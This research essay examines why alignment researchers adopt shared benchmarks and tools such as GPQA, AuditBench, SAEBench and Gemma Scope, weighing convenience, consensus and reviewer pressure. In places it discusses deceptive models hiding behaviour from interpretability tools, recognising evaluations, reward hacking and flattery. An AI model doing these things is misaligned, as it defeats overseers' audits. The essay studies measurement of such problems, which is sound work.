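*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025. GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 especially hard GPQA questions, was the second most popular overall and the most popular among Western developers. GPQA became famous for models' own scores on it, but Baack and colleagues point out that its stated goal was to help develop ways of verifying answers, not to evaluate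 what models can do. They found that developers also disagree about what other popular benchmarks are for. Only 53.7% of the releases that featured LiveCodeBench, a programming test, presented it as a test of coding, and some developers listed it under reasoning.

Ren and colleagues had already found that GPQA scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 with a measure of general capability that they built from a dozen other benchmarks. The average correlation between ordinary capability benchmarks is lower, at 0.68. They conclude that GPQA is a capability benchmark and that oversight methods developed on such datasets tend to be capability research under another name. The correlation supports the first conclusion better than the second, because it describes how well models answer the questions alone, while an oversight experiment measures how well a person does with a model's help.

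A benchmark's builders have little control over how others use it. The bias benchmark BBQ includes ordinary comprehension questions as a comparison for its ambiguous ones. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind nevertheless presented results on the comprehension questions as a safety metric.

GPQA is now almost useless for comparing models. GPT-4 scored 39% on the Diamond questions when the benchmark came out, and by September 2026 the best score on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page was 95.45%. Vals AI, which tests models independently, no longer runs it on new ones. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes GPQA as "clearly saturated". Saturation matters much less for its original purpose of studying oversight, because an oversight experiment needs a model with more knowledge than its supervisor. Developers could therefore abandon GPQA just when oversight researchers have the most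 reason to use it.

### Should alignment auditing have a shared score?

In August 2025 Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that part of alignment research should organise itself around a number. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, compares alignment with other kinds of machine learning research. People who design model architectures try to lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. People who work on efficiency try to raise throughput. These measures are imperfect, but researchers agree that improving them is probably progress. Alignment researchers have no equivalent, and Marks thinks this does four kinds of damage:

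- Newcomers don't know what to work on, so the field grows slowly.
- Nobody can tell which lines of research are paying off.
- Researchers defer to a few thought leaders, who have limited time, disagree with each other and may be wrong.
- A team learns little about whether its project is working until it publishes and sees how people react.

Marks's proposed remedy came from an experiment at Anthropic in which AI agents audited a model with different sets of tools. If researchers can measure which tools help an agent most, auditing researchers could make it their job to build tools that raise agents' success rate on a standard set of test models. Marks cautioned that there was only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits at the time, and that it had no open-source version. Marks also wanted tests based on flaws that had arisen by accident, such as the excessive flattery that led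 OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. Marks claimed only that the success rate had "the right shape" to become a measure of progress. AuditBench later put much of this proposal into practice.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, replied that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics", because they lead people astray. He argues that major scientific advances introduce new concepts, and nobody can specify beforehand which problems those concepts will solve. Predicting which puzzles in biology the theory of evolution would explain was about as hard as thinking of the theory. Physicists after Galileo would have had no idea which number to improve in order to reach later discoveries. Ngo also regards most of the harms Marks lists as normal in a healthy young science. He thinks newcomers should be unsure what to work on when the field is confusing, and researchers should learn to judge work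 for themselves instead of seeking a measure everyone accepts.

Marks agreed that a bad metric is worse than none, but said the proposal was for one particular metric rather than metrics in general, so a critic would need to show what was wrong with that one. Marks added that Ngo's historical argument counts against choosing any concrete problem in advance, whether or not progress on it is measurable. Solving a problem chosen in advance can also show that an insight is real, as the atomic bomb did for nuclear physics.

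Marks is right that a general distrust of metrics cannot show that this one is bad. But if most metrics proposed for young fields turn out badly, researchers should ask for strong evidence before using one to guide their work. Researchers who share a score might also still defer to thought leaders, because somebody has to choose the test models and everyone who uses the score relies on that choice.

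Two other researchers raised the kind of specific objection Marks had asked for. Fabien Roger argued that building good test models is the hardest and most valuable part, and that the agents matter much less. Roger expects a given auditing method to succeed on a given test model either nearly always or hardly ever. If so, an average success rate can hide which models a tool exposes. With ten test models, a tool that always exposes five and never exposes the rest averages 50%, as does a tool that works half the time on each. But the first tool has solved part of the problem, and a second tool that exposed the other five models would complete it. Marks agreed that test models are important, but replied that agents make audits easy to repeat, whereas human auditors can't start afresh once they know the answer. Marks also gave more weight than Roger to gradual improvements in the score.

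Ryan Greenblatt found the proposal reasonable, but worried most that the test models would be too unlike the cases of misalignment that matter. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so just questioning them cleverly works very well. Greenblatt doesn't expect that to work on the most worrying AI systems, so a score based on today's models could reward the wrong tools. Better test models also take a lot of work to build. Marks estimated that the existing one took 8 to 12 months of full-time work, though a similar one might now take 1.5 to 3.

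All four writers care about detecting misalignment, so they accept the first claim in the table. Ngo rejects using a score to steer research, Roger and Greenblatt question what particular scores would mean, and Marks himself claimed only that the metric was promising. Any of them could still run a new tool on AuditBench to compare it with others, and the count of users would be the same whichever of them did so.

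### What researchers say they believe

Asking researchers directly would avoid some of this guesswork. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that builds benchmarks for compassion in AI systems, tried this in July 2026. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* included the statement "Benchmarks will become useless due to eval awareness", where eval awareness means a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. In a footnote, CaML explained that it mainly meant safety and alignment benchmarks, and that "useless" meant people should no longer treat the results as evidence of how models behave outside tests. Respondents were asked to consider roughly the next two years. The statement therefore concerns the second claim, that the score measures the problem, but it covers safety benchmarks as a group.

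According to CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, a panel of 14 researchers answered first, on a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). The public then cast 1,444 votes on 15 statements (about 96 per statement) through the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Neither group represents alignment researchers well. One commenter, Howie Lempel, estimated that close to half of the panel worked mainly on animal welfare, digital minds or extreme suffering. The scale also didn't distinguish people who were undecided from people who held a middling view.

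CaML charted the average answers to the benchmark statement without discussing them. The comments are more revealing because they show how differently people understood the statement. One respondent thought that alignment benchmarks would become useless because models would hide their motives, but was less sure about capability tests. Another thought "useless" was too strong but feared that benchmarks could create harmful false confidence. A third was more worried about reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. A fourth suggested testing models continually without telling them, so that recognising a test would make no difference. Another commenter, Vasco, objected that the answer could be anything from strong disagreement to strong agreement, depending on whether the statement meant 90% or 99.9% of benchmarks and how useless they had to be.

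CaML also polled people about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, for which SAEs are one tool. Among public respondents, 84% agreed that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from such tools. The panel was divided, with an average of +0.4 and a standard deviation of 2.6. CaML did not ask how many respondents used SAEs. But someone who expects deceptive models to evade interpretability tools can still use SAEBench to choose between two SAEs, because even the better one may miss what a deceptive model hides.

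## How much of the use follows from what is free and ready to run?

Someone who doubts that SAEs will ever expose a deceptive model may still download Gemma Scope, because the alternative is to train SAEs from scratch. The convenience explanation treats this decision as a comparison of costs and benefits. Let v be the value of an artifact to a project and c the cost of getting it to work, both in weeks of work. A researcher takes the free artifact instead of building one whenever

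c_own − c_free > v_own − v_free

Suppose custom SAEs would save a project five more weeks than free ones, but would take twenty weeks to train, while the free ones take one week to set up. The researcher would spend nineteen extra weeks to save five, so they use the free ones. Everyone else for whom custom SAEs are worth less than nineteen extra weeks does the same, including people who think rather poorly of the free ones. Only people with an unusual need or a quick way to train SAEs will build their own.

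### The cost of building a suite

One reason Lieberum and colleagues gave for releasing Gemma Scope was that the expense of training a comprehensive suite of SAEs was limiting SAE research outside industry. Earlier work on modern language models had mostly covered a single layer, and many of those models were proprietary, which made it harder for outsiders to build on the results.

Gemma Scope covers every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter version. It contains over 2,000 SAEs, counting variants with different numbers of active features, and its licence lets anyone reuse them. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and training the SAEs took more than 20% of that. A university group with eight data-centre chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, would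 need about seven months to train the SAEs again if nothing went wrong.

Storage is a second obstacle. An SAE learns from activations, so its builders first run the language model over billions of tokens (words or parts of words) and save the resulting vectors. In Gemma 2 9B each vector has 3,584 entries, and each entry takes up 4 bytes. For 8 billion tokens at one location in one layer, that comes to

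8 × 10⁹ × 3,584 × 4 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

or about 100 tebibytes. The whole project saved about 20 pebibytes, roughly two hundred times as much. Lieberum and colleagues could have recomputed the activations for each training run, but they estimated that storing them for 10 to 100 days usually cost a tenth as much as regenerating them once, or less. Their disks also had to be fast, because training a single SAE on the 9B model without delays meant reading more than a gibibyte per second.

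Gemma Scope 2 would be harder still to match. Google DeepMind reports storing about 110 petabytes of data for it, around five times as much as for the first Gemma Scope, and training over a trillion parameters. The suite covers five sizes of Gemma 3, each in a base and a chat version, and adds tools that follow features across several layers. According to Google DeepMind's technical paper, doubling the number of layers would ordinarily quadruple the computation for these tools, but its engineers wrote software so that it only roughly doubles.

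These figures are for whole suites, and training a few small SAEs takes far less compute. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained their own on ten language models, mostly with 5 million tokens per model, compared with 4 to 16 billion for each Gemma Scope SAE. They had an unusual reason to train their own, which was to learn which features reappear when training starts from a different random point. Convenience is therefore a strong explanation for studies that need good SAEs at every layer, and a weaker one for studies that could manage with a few small ones.

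The main resource needed for alignment auditing is labour. Marks estimated that one test model took 8 to 12 months of full-time work, about 30% of which went into getting a new training technique to work. Later builders don't have to repeat that part, and Marks now considers 1.5 to 3 months per model possible. At that rate, building one model for each of AuditBench's 14 behaviours would take 21 to 42 person-months. AuditBench's own models may have needed less work each, because its builders reused four recipes. Even so, a small team with a new auditing tool has a strong reason to test it on the 56 existing models.

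### How defaults spread

Gemma Scope contains 2,000 SAEs, but its documentation makes it easy for a newcomer to choose one. Google's model page for one part of the suite, *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, includes a few lines of code that use SAELens, an open-source library for loading and training SAEs. The code loads the "canonical" SAE for a chosen layer and width (the number of features in the SAE's dictionary). This is the SAE whose average number of active features is closest to 100, and Google expects it to be "reasonably useful for most tasks". A user who copies the code accepts that sparsity level without having to consider others. It is unclear how many people have done this, because Hugging Face does not track downloads for that page.

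A default at one organisation can also limit what researchers elsewhere are able to study. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind trained a wider range of SAEs at four depths (25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model) than at other layers. In the largest Gemma 3 model, these are layers 16, 31, 40 and 53. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, provides written labels for the features at those four layers. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested whether such labels still apply in other languages. It analysed the features themselves at all 62 layers but tested the labels at only those four.

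Teaching passes defaults on to people who have not yet formed a view. ARENA, a course that trains people for technical AI safety work, includes a long set of SAE exercises by Callum McDougall. McDougall's *Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) says the core material begins with SAELens and Neuronpedia, and it shows students how to load released SAEs. McDougall later led the Gemma Scope 2 project, and Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the ARENA exercises will switch from the old suite to the new one. The announcement also recommends a width and sparsity that should suit most people. Old defaults can survive such a switch, though, as on Neuronpedia, where Google DeepMind advises beginners to start with the demo of the original Gemma Scope because it has more introductory material.

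The sociologist Joan Fujimura described a similar process in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988). In the 1980s many laboratories began studying oncogenes, genes that can help turn a normal cell cancerous. Fujimura attributed much of the shift to a package that combined a theory of cancer with standardised techniques for manipulating DNA. The techniques let newcomers set up workable projects with less trial and error, and the theory gave them a reason to expect that the results would matter. Laboratories with quite different interests could use both.

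SAEs now come in a comparable package of free weights, a library, a website and a course. Students who learn to use these tools also learn to think of an activation as a sum of a few meaningful features. If many of them later say they believe this, the tools will have partly produced their agreement, much as benchmarks helped produce agreement on deep learning.

### The reasons that researchers give

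Some papers explain why they used a released artifact. The clearest explanation is in *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025), which introduces a less resource-intensive way to score how interpretable an SAE is. It used released SAEs, mainly from SAEBench and Gemma Scope, to save the computation needed to train new ones and to allow a fair comparison with SAEBench. The first reason is convenience, but comparable scores would still be valuable even if training an SAE took no computation.

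Availability also affected what Gulko and colleagues could find out. SAEBench ranks a design called Matryoshka highest, but they left it out of their comparison of designs because they had no published SAEBench scores for it. They called the SAEBench scores they did have "ground truth" and chose the weight of one term in their formula to agree with those scores as closely as possible. This raised the rank correlation between the two benchmarks from 0.55 to 0.71. The agreement is therefore weaker support for SAEBench than an independent result would be, because they had partly fitted their formula to SAEBench's scores.

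Karne chose Gemma Scope 2 and Neuronpedia for a different reason. They are popular, and the study aimed to audit the tools "practitioners actually use". It found that features whose labels describe a topic missed that topic in Serbian up to four times more often than in reworded English. A count of users would include this study as another adoption, even though its result is a criticism. Neither consensus nor convenience explains this kind of use well, and the more popular an artifact becomes, the more such studies it should attract.

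Stated reasons are weak evidence of how common each motive is. Authors seldom explain a choice they expect readers to find normal, so the most automatic uses go unexplained. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) is more typical in that it describes Gemma Scope 2 as a comprehensive open-source suite, which is a reason of sorts but doesn't separate the quality of the SAEs from their availability.

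### Layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B

When papers share an arbitrary setting, one may have copied it from another. The best candidate in SAE research is layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) lists 252 SAEs that come with SAEBench. Half are for Gemma 2 2B, and all of those are at layer 12. Gulko and colleagues used the same layer to compare SAE designs and widths. Chanin used it to test SAEBench's reliability, calling the Gemma Scope SAE there "canonical". *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, October 2026) also used layer 12, to test a new kind of SAE.

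Researchers who study a single layer often choose one near the middle, such as layer 12. If half of them would choose layer 12 anyway, the chance of four later papers all matching SAEBench is 1 in 16, compared with about 1 in 457,000 if each team had picked one of the model's 26 layers at random. Layer 12 is also more practical to use because Gemma Scope offers two widths at every layer of the 2B model, but four more only at layer 12. The five papers are not independent either, since Chanin is an author of at least three of them.

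The repeated use of layer 12 is therefore good evidence that released materials influence how researchers set up their experiments. But it is almost no evidence of whether they think SAEBench measures the right thing. Teams would use layer 12 whether they considered the metrics valid or merely customary, because the SAEs and earlier scores are already available for that layer.

Some researchers keep the default model, Gemma 2 2B, but depart from the default layer. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) examines how deleting half of a model's weights affects SAEs, and reports SAEBench metrics layer by layer. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) uses layers 10, 14, 18 and 22.

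The transcoder paper also suggests that relying on one layer is risky. It compares SAEs, which reconstruct a single vector, with skip transcoders, which predict a component's output from its input. One of its SAEBench metrics is absorption, in which a feature for "starts with S" misses some of the words it should cover. Transcoders had less absorption than SAEs at layers 10, 14 and 22 but about twice as much at layer 18 (53.3 against 26.3), so a team that tested only layer 18 would have reported the opposite result. The scores varied so much, however, that some of these differences could be noise.

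### Did rival suites draw users away?

Google DeepMind is no longer the only source of free SAEs. Two months after Gemma Scope, He, Shu and colleagues released 256 SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in *Llama Scope* (2024). They wanted to spare others redundant training and hoped that open suites would become a "common language" for the field. In May 2026, the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* added SAEs for seven Alibaba models and showed how developers could use them to correct faults such as switching languages mid-answer.

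| Suite | Builder | Language models | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, part of 27B | Three locations in each layer |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Fudan University and partners | Llama 3.1 8B | Four locations in each layer |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Google DeepMind | Five sizes of Gemma 3, base and chat | Three locations in each layer, plus cross-layer tools |
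| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Alibaba | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | One location in each layer |

These suites compete less directly than they seem to, because an SAE for one family of models is of little use on another. Gemma Scope doesn't meet the needs of someone studying Qwen. In January 2026, before Qwen-Scope existed, *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) reported results from SAEs that the researchers had trained themselves for two Qwen3 models. They used their software library's default settings and did no tuning for those models. Qwen-Scope could attract researchers who would otherwise train their own SAEs for Qwen, without taking anyone from Gemma Scope.

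No public count shows how many people use each suite, and a handful of papers is not a representative sample. In those from the months after Qwen-Scope's release, researchers mostly added suites. Karne used Gemma Scope 2 for the main results and Llama Scope to check them. In November 2026 Delisle and Tan tested both Gemma Scope suites, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope alongside their own SAEs. A new suite can also spread an older one's design. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another set of SAEs for Qwen3, trained on 14 graphics chips, and says that its methods follow and extend Gemma Scope's.

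Vafaii and colleagues were still using Gemma 2 2B in October 2026, although Gemma Scope 2 was also free and covered newer models, so price cannot explain their choice. A more likely reason is that SAEBench and the original Gemma Scope had made Gemma 2 2B the model on which researchers could compare new methods with old ones. Convenience may have decided which model people used in 2024, and the need for comparable scores may have kept them using it.

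The compute advantage of using ready-made SAEs could shrink. Vafaii and colleagues' method matched Gemma Scope's SAEs on one SAEBench metric, which tests whether single features detect named concepts, after about 6 million training tokens, compared with 8 billion for Gemma Scope. The new method does more computation on each token, so these counts don't measure the difference in total compute. But if good SAEs come to need little compute to train, more researchers will be able to choose for reasons other than compute.

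### Evidence from mice and cell cultures

The evidence so far doesn't show whether free access causes use, because free artifacts might also be better. Any correlation between runnable code and citations has the same problem. A cleaner test would compare use of the same artifact before and after the cost of access changed.

In the late 1990s, the US National Institutes of Health made agreements that lowered the cost to academics of using certain genetically engineered mice. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) linked engineered mice to the papers that had introduced them. The agreements covered only some of the mice, which allowed a difference-in-differences comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that papers building on the affected mice rise from 10 a year to 15, while papers building on the other mice rise from 10 to 12. Without the agreements, papers building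 on the affected mice would probably also have risen by 2 a year, so the estimated effect is (15 − 10) − (12 − 10), or 3 papers a year.

Murray and colleagues found that follow-on research increased significantly after access to research mice became cheaper. The mice were no better than before, so merit cannot explain the increase. This is the strongest evidence that convenience can increase use, although it comes from another field.

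Murray and colleagues also report that much of the increase came from researchers exploring more diverse lines of work, and that openness brought in new researchers and did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. These findings suggest that free artifacts need not narrow a field. Gemma Scope resembles the mice, because people can use it to study many different questions. SAEBench is less like them, since a benchmark is meant to get researchers to measure the same thing, and one that is easier to run could well make their work more alike.

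Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern studied biological resource centres, which MIT News describes as "living libraries" of research materials such as cell cultures. Materials in these centres might lead to more research simply because scientists deposit the most important ones. To separate this from the effect of the centres themselves, *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants* (2011) uses cases in which outside events moved materials from one institution to another. These moves did not depend on how promising a material was, so Furman and Stern could compare the change in research building on it after the move with the trend for similar materials that had not moved. They concluded that effective institutions increase the impact of the discoveries they hold.

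This result supports the convenience explanation less directly than the mouse example does. A resource centre makes materials easier to obtain, but it also certifies that they are correctly labelled, and a scientist might value the certification more than the easier access. The same ambiguity arises when SAELens lists a suite or ARENA teaches it. Both make the suite easier to use, and a newcomer may take either as a sign that experts have checked it.

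### When the convenient choice is also a good one

Developers choose what to release, so the fact that an artifact is free can itself suggest that it has merit. For example, Google DeepMind is unlikely to have used a fifth as much compute as it took to train GPT-3 on a method its researchers thought worthless.

However, that evidence counts only once, because groups that would have used any free suite add nothing to it. The builders' confidence can also change after researchers have come to depend on their work. By December 2025 Google DeepMind had deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs after disappointing results, but it released Gemma Scope 2 in the hope that others would find it useful. The second release was larger than the first but probably a weaker endorsement of the method. Google DeepMind also did not endorse a way of scoring SAEs. Its technical paper repeats the 2024 statement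 that there is no consensus on a reliable metric, although SAEBench had appeared in the meantime.

Convenience is a good explanation for why a team that has decided to study SAEs uses Gemma Scope and starts at layer 12, but a weaker one for why the team studies SAEs at all. Both Gemma Scope papers point out that SAEs take far more resources than steering vectors, which push a model's activations in a chosen direction, and probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. Free suites have removed most of that difference for a handful of models but have not reversed it. A researcher who picks SAEs over a probe must expect something from them that the probe can't provide, or expect reviewers, employers or colleagues to value the result more.

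## Do reviewers push researchers towards the same benchmark?

To publish at a machine learning conference, a researcher has to satisfy a few anonymous reviewers, usually other researchers in the field. If reviewers expect scores on a particular benchmark, leaving them out risks rejection. The reviewer explanation is that researchers run the benchmark to avoid that risk, whatever they think of the benchmark.

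### Running the test before anyone asks

Let q be the probability that some reviewer asks for a missing comparison, d the drop in the paper's chance of acceptance if that happens, and R the cost of a rejection in weeks. It is worth running the benchmark in advance if doing so takes fewer weeks than

q × d × R

Suppose each of three reviewers independently has a 20% chance of asking for a benchmark that a paper left out. The chance that at least one asks is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If a request lowers the chance of acceptance by 15 percentage points, and a rejection adds 12 weeks of revising and resubmitting, the expected delay from leaving the benchmark out is 0.49 × 0.15 × 12, or about 0.9 weeks. Running the benchmark in advance therefore saves time on average if it takes two days, but not if it takes two weeks. A free benchmark with good software can thus become routine with very little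 pressure from reviewers.

When an author runs a benchmark because they expect reviewers to ask for it, the published paper shows the scores but not the reason. The reviews may not show it either. If 100 papers are submitted without the benchmark, about 49 will draw a request for it. If 90 of them include it, only the other ten can draw a request, and about five will, even though the reviewers are equally demanding. A low count of requests could therefore mean that reviewers don't care about the benchmark, or that authors already know they do.

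Authors may also misjudge what reviewers want. Someone who always includes the scores never finds out whether a reviewer would have asked for them. Reviewers see the scores in almost every paper and may come to see them as required. The expectation could therefore persist even if few people held it strongly at first.

### Informative and customary requests

A request is informative if a possible result would change the reviewer's opinion of the paper's claims. Suppose a paper claims that its new SAE no longer has features that skip words they should cover. SAEBench's absorption metric could show that this is false, so a reviewer has a good reason to ask for it. If a paper claims that its SAE is good at steering a model's output, a reviewer might ask for results on AxBench, which compares steering methods with one another and with simply prompting the model. Prompting beat all the other methods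 when AxBench came out, so the comparison could easily undermine the paper's claim.

Reviewers make other requests only out of habit. A reviewer of Karne's study of feature labels in other languages could have asked for the SAEs' SAEBench scores, but those scores would not have changed how often the labels failed. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend interpreting a benchmark by first stating the conclusion one wants to draw from the score. A reviewer who can't state such a conclusion is probably asking for the score out of habit.

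Reviewers may first request a benchmark's results because they are informative, then keep requesting them out of habit after the evidence changes. For example, Chanin found two of SAEBench's metrics unreliable, so a reviewer who still wants the complete set is asking for two scores that may be of little use in judging the SAE.

If reviewers ask for a benchmark because they have examined it and think it valid, its use reflects expert judgement, though the judgement is the reviewers' and not necessarily the authors'. A few reviewers with firm views could account for a lot of use, since even authors who have never had them as reviewers will prepare for their requests. If reviewers ask for a benchmark only because other papers include it, they add no judgement of their own.

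### What "The Benchmark Lottery" says about reviewing

The best-known account of this pressure, *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021), predates SAE benchmarks. It argues that a method's success depends partly on whether it happens to suit the benchmarks its field has settled on. It also says that any machine learning researcher will eventually receive a review complaining that "the method was not evaluated on X or Y dataset". Over time, researchers drift towards safe choices. Once a benchmark is popular, reviewers may ask for it whether or not it suits the paper, which also makes a faulty benchmark hard to replace.

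Their main example is GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. They checked every paper with more than 500 citations that proposed an improvement to pretrained language models, and all of them used GLUE. This doesn't show that reviewers caused the uniformity, because GLUE was also free and made results comparable. The check would also have missed any papers that readers ignored for lacking GLUE scores, since those papers would not have reached 500 citations.

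A reviewer who insists on a particular set of tasks may determine which method looks best. Dehghani and colleagues also ranked about 55 models by their average score on four of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor. Across the 70 possible sets of four tasks, six different models came first.

Reviewers can also keep demanding a benchmark after the reason for using it is gone. SNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, came to seem mandatory for research on that problem. Researchers later found that a model could often predict the answer from only one of the two sentences.

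Dehghani and colleagues suggest that reviewers should treat benchmark scores as a sanity check on a new method instead of demanding that it beat the leader immediately. They point out that language processing conferences had already told reviewers not to reject a paper just because it didn't set a record. But the expectation that new methods set records has persisted. In 2026, Freiesleben and Zezulka still describe outperforming the best existing method on a benchmark as the "iron rule" of machine learning, a phrase they take from Moritz Hardt.

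Dehghani and colleagues know how reviewing works, and many authors will recognise the complaints they describe. But they call the process implicit and "not directly observable", and they describe common reviewer requests without measuring how often reviewers make them. They also wrote about large, established areas of machine learning. SAE research in 2026 is much smaller, and its reviewers may behave differently.

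### Looking for requests in public reviews

Some of the missing evidence could be collected because the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes its reviews. The Hugging Face dataset *ICLR 2026* contains review texts, each reviewer's rating and confidence, and the conference's decisions. It also includes when authors uploaded a revision during the exchange with reviewers. Anyone could search the reviews for requests for SAEBench or AxBench, then check whether the authors added the results.

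Such a count should cover only papers that don't already report the benchmark. Suppose 80 of 100 SAE papers already report SAEBench scores, and reviewers ask for them in six of the other 20. The rate of requests is then 30%, not 6%. Even 30% could understate the pressure on a typical paper, since SAEBench may have been plainly irrelevant to many of the 20.

It is unclear how often reviewers of SAE papers make these requests, or how often a missing comparison leads to rejection. One dissatisfied reviewer doesn't always prevent acceptance. ICLR accepted one paper in the dataset, on a different subject, even though a reviewer with a confidence of 5 gave it a rating of only 2.

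It is hard to tell from a single paper whether reviewers pushed researchers towards a benchmark. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs and scored them for interpretability with SAEBench and for usefulness in steering with AxBench. They found only a relatively weak association between the two. The October 2025 preprint already used both benchmarks, and ICLR published the paper in 2026, so the researchers probably didn't add them because ICLR's reviewers asked for them.

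The researchers may have expected reviewers to ask for these benchmarks, but they had a better reason to use them. They wanted to know whether interpretable SAEs are also good for steering, so they needed to measure both interpretability and steering. Using published benchmarks also spared them from having to defend their own measures. Interest in the question or concern about reviewers could each, on its own, have led to the same paper.

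Some reviews may not express an expert's opinion at all. ICLR's (2026) retrospective on its 2026 review process describes flagging reviews that a language model had probably written. The rules allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. A model might generate a request for a standard benchmark because such requests are common in the reviews it learned from. An author would feel the same pressure to comply, but the request would be poor evidence that experts value the benchmark.

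### Ideas whose value appears late

If reviewers push researchers towards the same benchmarks, ideas that score badly at first may lose out. In the position paper *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) borrow the term "exaptation" from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one purpose and later serves another. Bones in the jaws of early mammals' ancestors, for instance, became part of the middle ear. Research ideas can find new uses too, but only if researchers keep working on them long enough. Lotfi and colleagues argue that relying on benchmarks makes such ideas harder to publish and fund.

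Reviewers help push researchers towards the same benchmark because they are short of time, and a benchmark score is easier to check than the promise of an idea. When many reviewers take this shortcut, they make the same mistakes, so adding another reviewer corrects little. An established method also has an advantage in any comparison because researchers have spent years tuning it. Someone with a new approach must explain the idea and also redo much of that work to get a competitive score.

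Lotfi and colleagues give several examples of ideas that were slow to be accepted. Neural networks for translation existed in 1997, but statistical systems dominated for many years after. The LSTM, a neural network design also published in 1997, drew little attention while researchers favoured other methods, but it later powered voice assistants. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, which became a leading method of producing images, did not claim to beat existing methods. One reviewer thought it "may not yet be quite strong enough for NIPS", the conference now called NeurIPS.

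These examples are better evidence that ideas get delayed than that they get lost. NIPS accepted the 2014 paper despite the reviewer's doubts, and the LSTM paper also got published. Early neural translation had to wait for more data and computing power, so benchmarks may have correctly shown that it wasn't yet competitive. Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can point to the ideas that disappeared for good. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will turn out to matter.

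They think the risk is greater in alignment research. Whether a photograph contains a bird doesn't depend on who is judging, but people still disagree about what it means for a model to be aligned or interpretable. Decades of experience also suggest that scores on capability tests track real progress, while safety benchmarks have no such record. If reviewers demand one of these benchmarks early, researchers may improve a convenient score before anyone has checked that it measures the right thing. This seems a fair worry about SAEBench, but it applies less to AuditBench, which at least has an answer key.

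The case for standard comparisons is that research can go badly wrong without them. Dehghani and colleagues criticise benchmarks, but they also describe two fields that suffered from a lack of common rules. In research on recommender systems, which suggest products or films, papers split the same data differently and choose different metrics, and the choice of metric can reverse which method wins. Researchers who train AI systems on Atari games have used 49 games in some papers and 57 in others, and disagreed about whether losing a life ends the test. This freedom lets researchers find a setup that suits their method, perhaps without realising it. Dehghani and colleagues also cite a 2009 paper that blamed a decade of stagnation in information retrieval, the study of search, on researchers' failure to compare new methods with strong existing ones.

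A reviewer who asks for a standard test can prevent that kind of self-deception. Lotfi and colleagues do not object to this, but they want conferences to score papers under several systems at once, one rewarding novelty and another benchmark results, and to accept the best papers from each. They also suggest choosing partly at random between papers of nearly equal merit. Under these proposals, conferences could accept a new idea without a record score, but a paper that claims to have improved an SAE would still have to test the claim. Much of the disagreement therefore concerns requests that reviewers make out of custom, which do the least to protect readers from bad results.

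### Work that doesn't need reviewers' approval

Much alignment research appears on forums and lab blogs without formal review, which offers an unusual way to test the reviewer explanation. If fear of reviewers drives the use of standard benchmarks, researchers should use them less in unreviewed work than in conference papers. This test concerns review of the papers that use a benchmark, which is separate from whether the paper introducing the benchmark passed review. Statistical work has not linked the latter to uptake.

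Karvonen and colleagues announced SAEBench in December 2024 on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, and published it at a conference the following year. Readers could try the benchmark and argue about it in the comments before any conference had accepted it.

Two examples of unreviewed work treat existing benchmarks differently. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* described a method that AI agents had found for the same task, then volunteered that it was still untested on "real SAEBench". The comment needed no reviewer's approval, but its writer evidently thought readers would want to know this. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, on the blog of the research group EleutherAI, observes that there is only "weak consensus about which benchmarks to use" and adapts earlier evaluation methods to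 make its own. These examples don't show how common either attitude is.

A simple comparison of forum posts with conference papers could overstate or understate reviewers' influence. Posts often report early results that authors may not have had time to test thoroughly, so they could contain fewer benchmark scores even if reviewers had no influence. The difference could also be too small, because an author who plans to turn a post into a paper may run the benchmark with future reviewers in mind, and some of the post's readers probably review papers themselves.

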